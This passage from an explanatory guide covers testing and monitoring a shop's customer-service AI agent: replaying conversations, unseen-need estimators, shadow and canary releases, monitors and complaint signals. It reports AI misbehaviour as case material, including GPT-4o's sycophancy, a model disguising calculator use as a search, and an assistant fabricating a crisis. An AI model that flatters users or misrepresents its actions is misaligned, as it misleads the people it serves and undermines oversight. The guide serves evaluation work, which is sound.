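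To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to omit personal details from the summaries, and another model checks the group descriptions for any that remain. Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.

That last protection removes the rare needs that an author is most likely to miss. A need that appears once in the shop's sample of 400 probably accounts for about 25 conversations a month, so a minimum of 50 would hide it. Combining three months of conversations might raise the count above the minimum. Otherwise, somebody with permission to read the original conversations still has to read some of them.

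### Writing scenarios from ten million requests

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped requests in a similar way to build a benchmark. They started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share, and considered only the 250 largest groups. An AI model read 100 requests from each group, judged 233 of the groups coherent, and wrote a short description of each one.

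Independent developers turned these descriptions into scenarios. For each one, they invented a user's computer, with old emails, receipts, calendars and outdated web pages. They also wrote the criteria, all of which an agent has to meet to pass. Two people reviewed each computer, and two more had to approve the finished scenario. The benchmark has 100 scenarios, and the 90 that an AI judge grades have a median of 188 files. In the December results, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 62.5%.

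The best agent's 62.5% is its score on the benchmark's 100 scenarios, not the share of everyday requests it can handle. Koc and colleagues excluded needs outside the 250 largest groups, and the score gives every scenario equal weight, however common the request behind it. For privacy reasons, they cannot release the original requests or statistics about them, so nobody outside the project can measure what share of real requests the benchmark covers.

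Developers wrote the details of the scenarios around subjects supplied by real users. In one scenario, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits a group and name the files that determined the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. In 518 attempts, it failed solely because it didn't name the required files. The request asked for them, so the failures are fair, but a real user would probably care much more about the restaurant.

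The judge also made some mistakes. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. These mistakes matter more when one failed criterion fails the whole attempt.

The method is a good way for the shop to find common subjects for scenarios. Its staff could then reuse details from real conversations, with names and addresses changed, instead of inventing them.

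### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that reuses real conversations. The researchers took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI judges then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and looked for unfamiliar kinds. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic to check their forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

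They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests. This is good evidence for using a representative sample. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, because many of the rates hardly changed.

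The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Although the conversations were real, the replay software differed from the real product, and this environment gap caused most of the error.

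Replaying a conversation is harder for an agent, because the results its tools return depend on the state of the world at the time. A refund agent needs the order records as they stood on the day of the conversation. OpenAI tried having a language model imitate the tools for its coding agents. At first, another model comparing a real run with an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original run, a copy of the code, and past tool results, and could read from network services.

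Williams and colleagues' sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. A shop that sampled its requests the same way would miss every one that came with a photograph of a broken teapot.

Replaying will usually miss rare dangers, such as the fraudster who succeeds once in 50,000 conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A shop has far fewer conversations to replay.

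The shop could start by turning its 60 unmatched conversations into replays. The customer's later messages were replies to the old agent, so each replay should stop at the new agent's next reply or continue with a simulated user. Each replay also needs a pass criterion, which could reflect a mistaken policy even if the conversation is real.

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no conversations to replay, but old emails and phone notes may be a reasonable substitute. Williams and colleagues replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations, so even old conversations from a different group of users were useful.

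### People and failures missing from the logs

A sample of conversations leaves out people who never started one. Suppose 12,000 people open the shop's chat window each month, 2,000 close it without typing anything, and the suite covers what 85% of the other 10,000 wanted. If it also covers what all 2,000 wanted, its coverage across everyone who opened the window is 87.5%. If it covers none of them, coverage is 71%. Knowing which page each person came from might narrow that range.

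Other people never open the chat window. If the returns page says that only the buyer can have a refund, many gift recipients will read it and keep the jumper without asking. The sample might contain two gift recipients when hundreds of people have the same need, and the staff would conclude that gifts hardly matter. The mix of requests would change as soon as the shop announced a gift policy. Website searches for "gift receipt", parcels that arrive with no return request, and a few customer interviews could reveal this demand earlier.

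The logs do contain failures that users didn't notice, but nothing marks them. A customer who should have received £40 and got £30 may thank the agent and leave. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one way to search for them. AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the assistant was at fault. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults.

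In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant's code deleted whole rows. The conversation showed the mistake only because the user came back to complain. Otherwise, it would have looked like a polite, successful exchange. The search also starts with unhappy users, so it is badly suited to finding the cheerful customer whose refund was £10 too small. Comparing each refund with the order record would reveal the error.

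### Estimating what is still unseen

400 conversations won't show every kind of need, even among the people who do write in. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. They look at the species they caught only once or twice, since common species provide little information about the ones they missed.

Suppose the 400 conversations contain 52 kinds of need, of which 14 appear once and 7 appear twice. Write *n* for the number of conversations, *f*₁ for the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ for the number seen twice. The *Good–Turing estimator* gives the share of all conversations that belong to unseen kinds:

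*f*₁/*n* = 14/400 = 3.5%

This is because the next conversation is in much the same position as one taken out of the sample and compared with the other 399. For 14 of the 400, none of the others is of the same kind, so the next conversation has roughly a 14 in 400 chance of being a new kind. Alan Turing devised the estimator while breaking the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

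At 10,000 conversations a month, about 350 would involve needs that nobody has seen, though the margin of error is wide, from about 100 to 600. Even if the staff wrote good scenarios for all 52 kinds in this sample, the covered share would rise to only about 96.5%.

A second estimator, which Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a minimum for the total number of kinds:

52 + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 52 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 66

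The reasoning is easiest to follow if *N* rare kinds are all equally common, and each turns up λ times on average in a sample this size. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, gives the expected numbers of kinds seen no times, once and twice:

*f*₀ = *N*e^(−λ)  *f*₁ = *N*λe^(−λ)  *f*₂ = ½*N*λ²e^(−λ)

Substituting the last two into *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) gives exactly *f*₀, the number of unseen kinds. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number is larger than the formula gives, which is why 66 is a minimum. On these figures, the 14 unseen kinds would average 25 conversations a month each. If there are more than 14, that average must be lower.

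*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced both estimators to software testing. It treated the different paths a program can take as the species, and the millions of random inputs tried by a testing tool as the catch. After 12 hours the tool had found 4,944 paths through an image-reading program, and Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the formula implied about 5,200. By the end of a week the tool had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, since the tool later found more paths than that, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

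Both estimators assume that the chance of each kind turning up stays constant, but this tool changed its methods as it learned. Customers change too, so a sample from July is a poor guide to the needs that appear after Christmas. Böhme also warns that the estimates apply only to inputs the tool can generate. Similarly, the 3.5% covers unseen needs only among people who use the chat window, and leaves out customers who put a jumper in a drawer and never open the chat.

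The answers also depend on how finely the readers divide the conversations. If they treat every conversation as its own kind, the unseen share is 100%, and if they call everything "refund", it is zero. A sensible rule is to treat two needs as the same kind if one pass criterion would work for both. The staff should double-check the 14 kinds seen once, since each labelling mistake among them moves the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point. Some customers also want two things at once. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes a similar overlap in testing, where one input can belong to several species. To estimate a share of conversations, the readers should count only each customer's main need.

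### What two readers both miss

Another method, capture–recapture, estimates how many kinds of *failure* the readers have overlooked. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to reviews of software designs in 1992.

At the shop, two people read the same conversations separately. One finds 24 kinds of failure, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 24, so perhaps she finds half of everything. If her 20 are half, the total is 40:

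24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the readers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 kinds, which leaves 8 of the estimated 40 unseen. With lists this short, the estimate is subject to chance, and the true total could be anywhere from 32 to nearly 50. A smaller overlap would imply more unseen kinds. If only 4 kinds were on both lists, the readers would have found 40 kinds between them, but the estimated total would be 120.

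The calculation assumes that one reader's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both readers tend to notice the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, for the same reason that scenario authors miss the same needs. The first reader's list is then full of obvious failures, so the second reader finds a larger share of that list than she would of all the failures. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

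The estimate of unseen kinds can be too low by any amount. Suppose there are 40 noticeable kinds of failure, of which the first reader finds 60% and the second finds 50%. The expected counts are 24 for the first reader, 20 for the second and 12 found by both. The formula correctly gives a total of 40, which is 8 more than the 32 the readers found between them. If there are also 100 kinds that neither reader can recognise, perhaps because both think a polite refusal is good service, the counts stay the same. The formula still gives 8 unseen kinds, when the real number is 108.

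The shop should therefore treat 8 as a minimum, and choose its readers, like its authors, from different groups.

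## Finding missed failures after release and revising the suite

The shop learned from the 400 conversations what its suite had missed in the past month. Next month it will have a new version of the agent and some customers with needs that nobody has seen before. The staff therefore need ways to notice failures after a release and a routine for turning them into better scenarios. Two large AI companies have published detailed accounts of failures that their tests missed, and in both cases users reported them.

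### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI was ready to release a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked it. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff also talked to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

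The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions someone who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI agreed something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

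The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already had a rule against this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy. The main fault was that no release test measured it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI had already trained the update partly on the same kind of rating.

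Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and their reporting confirms the main sequence of events in the company's account. OpenAI said its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem before the release.

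The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing recent gains in science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, didn't arrive until August. Public complaints led to a rollback within days, but a less obvious and more dangerous form of sycophancy continued for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though the reporters do not trace these cases to a particular version.

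### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In March and April 2026 its users complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates | Days live | What went wrong for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
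| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | It became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 | It wrote worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort. The company guessed that users would prefer this, but they did not. The tests had measured the trade-off correctly, so this was a requirement gap.

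The second change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its older reasoning once, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent continued working but lost track of why it was doing things. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small parts of a program), and end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

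The shop's suite would miss a bug like this. A simulated user answers within seconds, so a test conversation never includes an hour-long pause unless somebody builds one in. The shop's table of factors has no row for pauses either, although plenty of customers must go to look for a receipt and come back much later.

The third change added an instruction for the model to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer in most cases, and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal testing found no problems. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

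A drop that small is hard to detect. If a change lowers an agent's pass rate from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running the same scenarios on both versions can reduce that number, but in a suite of 25 scenarios, one extra failure lowers the score by 4 points, more than the drop itself.

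Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual ones. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company credits the solution to people who sent reports through the feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, had analysed 6,852 of her own session files and found the agent reading less before it edited code. InfoQ considers this close to what the three causes would produce, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings. Another user suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money, and a third reported that the length limit was still in the instructions after Anthropic had announced its removal.

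### What each company did next

Both companies wrote their own accounts and had reasons to present their mistakes as honest and fixable. It is easier to check whether they did what they promised than to determine their motives.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports progress in minimising sycophancy, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, describes new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance.

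Anthropic promised mainly to test more broadly and release more slowly. More of its staff would use the exact version customers use. It would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent would have a *soak period* of limited use before a wider release.

The difference makes sense. OpenAI overruled a warning from its own testers, so more tests alone might not have helped. Anthropic had no clear warning of the second and third changes from its tests or staff.

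Anthropic had made similar promises in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025. After its evaluations missed three infrastructure bugs, it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on live systems. Seven months later, Claude Code got worse for different reasons. This suggests that repairing the last failure gives limited protection against the next one, though it doesn't prove that the earlier repairs failed, since they dealt with other kinds of fault.

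### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, a new agent receives copies of live requests while the old agent keeps serving customers. Software withholds the new agent's replies from customers and blocks its payments, and staff compare what the new agent would have done with what the old agent did.

A shadow run of the new agent can reveal crashes, broken tools and changed decisions without anyone writing a scenario. If the old agent refuses 7% of refund requests and the new one would refuse 12%, someone can read the cases where the two disagree. Because the requests arrive in real time, a shadow run can also include a customer who disappears for an hour. Replaying saved messages one after another would skip that pause.

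A shadow run, like a replay, can't show how customers react to the new agent. It would have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if someone had compared the tone of the replies.

The staff should decide what counts as a good enough result before they look at any, because a team that has spent weeks on an agent will otherwise be tempted to explain away whatever it finds. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* with a program that monitors a personal assistant's output for fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the program repeatedly raised a false alarm, which Wu fixed before the program could affect anything. The program then had to meet conditions written down in advance before its warnings could page anyone.

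### Small first releases

The next stage, called a *canary release*, is to give the new agent to a small share of customers. Staff can now see how customers react to it, including how many ask for a person, give up, or write again the next day.

A small release is good at finding common failures. By the rule of three, 60 conversations have about a 95% chance of revealing a failure that affects one conversation in 20. If the shop sends 5% of its traffic to the new agent, it reaches 60 conversations in about four days.

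Rare failures take much longer to appear. A failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 needs about 3,000 conversations to have the same chance of occurring at least once. That takes nine days at the shop's full traffic and six months at 5% of it. No shop will wait six months, so most rare failures will reach the full release. A small release is therefore mainly useful for limiting how many people a common failure can hurt.

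Even when a failure occurs in the small group, someone has to recognise it. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was already sending changes to canary groups first. One bug it described that autumn sent some requests to the wrong servers, starting with 0.8% of requests to one model on 5 August. The company's evaluations didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 29 August, a routine change to traffic distribution made the bug much more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. A failure rate can therefore jump without any change to the agent, so a good first week doesn't rule out serious problems later.

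GPT-4o's A/B test was also a small release to real users, but it gave the wrong result because OpenAI measured whether people liked the replies. A shop that judged its agent by how quickly conversations ended would have the same problem, since a polite refusal ends a conversation quickly.

### Monitors

A *monitor* is a program that checks an agent's behaviour while it serves customers. The simplest kind enforces a rule, for example by raising an alert if a refund goes to an account that did not pay for the order.

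Krentsel and colleagues also recommend monitoring the assumptions behind the tests. The shop's original suite assumed that everyone asking for a refund had paid. A monitor could have counted conversations in which the customer's name differed from the name on the order, which might have revealed gift recipients before any of them complained. But someone would have had to notice the assumption first. Krentsel and colleagues add that each alert should trigger a response chosen in advance, such as pausing the release or switching back to the old agent.

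*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, nearly all of which kept passing while it was failing. In one case, an error page got into the notes that the assistant was summarising, and the assistant sent its user a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist. A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the failures. The contrast between what the person found and what the checks caught is partly due to selection, because Wu studied only failures that the automated checks had missed.

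Wu then built the monitor described above to do some of that reading automatically. In offline tests, its fixed rules caught all six examples of failures Wu already knew about and none of the four examples of new kinds of failure. Of 24 past incidents, 16, such as a job that never ran, had left no trace in what the user received, so no program that reads the output could have found them. The monitor raised no alerts during 12 days of live use. Wu did not count this as success, because it gave no evidence that the monitor's alerts would be right.

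This is one small system with one operator, and Wu built and judged the monitor with help from an AI model. But we would expect this result if monitors, like scenarios, mostly cover what their authors have already thought of. Wu's other remedy was to have the operator spend half an hour each week reading the assistant's output as a user would, without being allowed to write code. These sessions kept finding more problems than the automated checks did, and the shop could easily copy them.

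### Complaints

Complaints ended both of the cases above, but most failures produce none. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no open sign of it. Another 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same requests, they failed far less often, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible.

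If the 12% held for the shop, a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 would produce a visible sign in about one out of 8,300. The staff would need 25,000 conversations, or two and a half months of full traffic, to have a 95% chance of seeing a sign. Customers who are owed money probably complain more than people chatting with a free assistant, so the wait might be shorter.

Complaints also come disproportionately from skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the users least skilled with AI, compared with 22.1% among highly skilled users. Suppose each group has 100 failures. The skilled users would show some sign of trouble in about 78 of theirs and the unskilled in about 14, so a manager who counted complaints would think the skilled users' problems were about five times as common. Most of a shop's customers will leave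 without complaining. Even with Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, many of whom can produce a reproducible example, finding the failures took weeks.

The shop can make complaining easier with a button in the chat that sends the whole conversation to a person. It should also count other signs of failure, such as a second conversation about the same order.

### Working out what was at fault

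Once somebody has found a failure, the obvious response is to change the agent's instructions until it stops. Krentsel and colleagues propose a longer procedure, because the agent may not have been at fault:

1. Keep the evidence needed to reproduce the failure.
2. Decide whether to change the agent, the requirements, the assumed conditions, the test, or a safeguard around them.
3. Revise whatever was at fault.
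4. Run the tests again.
5. Release gradually, with limits on how many people the change can affect, clear conditions for stopping, and a tested way back.

Suppose the shop had followed these steps on the day the woman with the jumper wrote in, when its suite still consisted of 60 scenarios about buyers.

The staff save the conversation, the agent's instructions, the refund policy as it stood that day, and everything the tools returned, because asking the agent again may not reproduce the failure. *Chronicle* (2026) offers software teams a way to record every step of a failed run, then run new code at chosen steps while the recording supplies the rest. On six recorded failures, the resulting tests caught each original fault and accepted the repaired version.

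*Decide what was at fault.* Four questions cover most cases, and more than one answer can be yes:

| Question | If yes, revise | For the jumper |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break a written rule? | The agent | No, it followed the refund policy |
| Did the rules allow something the shop would reject? | The requirements | Yes, they said nothing about gifts |
| Did the situation differ from those in the suite? | The scenarios and test data | Yes, every test customer was a buyer |
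| Did a scenario cover the situation but pass the wrong behaviour? | The pass criterion | No, there was no such scenario |

The same questions distinguish the faults in Claude Code. The lower reasoning effort complied with the company's rules but still disappointed users. The idle-session bug broke the intended rule in a situation the tests didn't cover.

The owner of the refund policy decides that a gift recipient may have an exchange or store credit, and that the agent must not reveal the price. The staff then update the agent's instructions, write a scenario, and put a gift order in the test database. A person has to approve the new pass criterion, because a model that wrote the scenario from the saved conversation could record the agent's polite refusal as the right answer. Models made a similar mistake in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), in which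 researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 software changes and had AI models write tests for the faulty versions. The tests treated between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour.

The staff should rerun the whole suite after a repair, because the repair can break something else. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten AI models as they made a series of changes to the same software. Every model's most common first failure was breaking something that had already worked, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. At the shop, a generous new rule about gifts might lead the agent to give store credit to anyone who says the word "gift".

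*Gradual release.* The shop gives the revised agent to 5% of customers and stops the rollout if the agent issues credit for any order without evidence of a gift. Until the policy's owner decides what gift recipients should get, the agent can pass them to a person. Krentsel and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to reversible actions while a question like this is open. The shop should also reply to the woman's message.

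### From one jumper to a class of requests

A scenario about a birthday jumper guards only against a repeat of that case, not against similar failures elsewhere. In Wu's system, the operator fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool created the same fault in eight others. Faults of a given kind stopped coming back only when the operator wrote an automated check for every fault of that kind.

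To find the class, the staff can ask which assumption failed. Here it was that the person asking for a refund had paid for the order and could identify it. They can then break the assumption in different ways:

| Who writes in | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| The woman with the jumper | Exchange or store credit, without revealing the price |
| A husband returning a coat that his wife bought | Refund to his wife's card |
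| An assistant returning a chair for her manager | Refund to the company's card, with no details of other orders |
| A gift recipient who has lost the order number | Find the order from the parcel label, then treat it as any other gift |
| A buyer who has lost the order number | Check her identity, find the order, refund her card |
| A stranger who claims that somebody else's order was a gift | No credit, and a transfer to staff |

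The last row is there to catch an agent that has become too generous.

The developers should see the incident and some of the other cases, but the rest should stay hidden in case somebody writes a rule that works only for jumpers. Sion and April's framework similarly gives the builder the case that failed, but not the tests that found it or a suggested repair.

Two hidden scenarios are weak evidence, because an agent that mishandles half the class would pass both a quarter of the time. With five scenarios, it would pass them all 3% of the time, so the staff will often have to write a few more than they intended.

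Some rows have no obvious answer. If the coat was on the wife's own account, perhaps her husband should have to ask her before returning it. Sion and April would record such a case as an open question instead of letting the test writer decide.

Krentsel and colleagues would keep a record of the whole repair, which they call a *lesson*. It includes the class of failure, the diagnosis, the evidence, where the repair applies, who owns it, and what should prompt a review. Without this record, someone who finds the assistant with the chair two years later won't know why she is there.

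### Suites that only chase past incidents

Adding a scenario after every complaint makes a suite better at catching old failures, but not necessarily new ones. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's checks, as they stood before each one, could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would stop 13 of them from happening again. In 12 cases, the original checks missed the incident because they had no category for that sort of problem.

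A suite built from complaints is also biased towards confident customers, who are more likely to complain. The staff can measure how much it relies on complaints by recording where each scenario came from. If 40 of the last 50 came from complaints, they should take the next few from the monthly random sample, the table of factors, or the weekly half hour of reading. It may also help to ask a support worker what could break without anybody noticing, since incidents are a poor way to find such failures.

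### Retiring scenarios

Old scenarios can become wrong when policies change. Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60. The scenario with a 31-day-old order still lists a refusal as the correct response, so an agent that rightly grants the refund now fails. If the developers trust the suite, they will teach the agent to refuse customers who are owed a refund.

Krentsel and colleagues compare the problem to the expert systems of earlier decades, which stored specialists' knowledge as thousands of explicit rules. The rules began to contradict each other, and maintaining them became expensive. In their example, a team doubles a time limit because an outside service is slow. Once the service is fast again, the longer limit has no purpose, and copying it to a product that needs quick answers would be a mistake.

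The shop should retire or rewrite a scenario when its situation can no longer occur or its pass criterion is no longer right. The owner can check this whenever the policy or a tool changes. The shop should keep a scenario that the agent always passes, since it may reveal a later regression. If running it costs too much, the staff can run it monthly instead of after every edit.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers worked around a fault that sometimes made Claude lose the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. According to Anthropic's account of that summer, the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. For the same reason, before the staff retire a scenario because they believe the problem is fixed, they should check that the agent still handles the situation and a few variations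 of it.

They should also check that old scenarios can still fail. Wu found that 67 automated checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. This was discovered when somebody deliberately broke the system and a check still passed.

Scores from before and after a revision of the suite are not comparable. If last year's agent passed 96% of the old suite and this year's passes 91% of the new one, the agent may still have improved. The only way to tell is to run the old agent on the new suite.

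### Who decides what users are owed

The revision procedure requires someone who can tell that a behaviour was wrong. Krentsel and colleagues leave this to *stakeholders*, people with the authority to judge the results and change the requirements. Stakeholders may be users or people who act for them, such as product managers and compliance reviewers, who are expected to find out in detail what users want.

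GPT-4o shows how difficult this can be. Users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version, but its loudest critics were also users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it, some people said they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that decides what it owes its users has to resist basing that decision on what brings them back.

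At the shop, the gift recipient wants something that fits, the buyer may not want her to learn the price, and the shop would rather not pay to satisfy either of them. Consumer law sets a minimum, but beyond that somebody has to choose how to balance these interests. If nobody else does, whoever writes the pass criterion makes the choice, and that may be a junior tester or an AI model. The agent will then apply that choice to every gift recipient.

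A named manager should make the decision, after hearing from support staff and a few people who have tried to return presents. Krentsel and colleagues suggest showing people the concrete case and asking for their own judgment before they see what the agent recommends. A manager who reads the agent's polite refusal first may find it reasonable.
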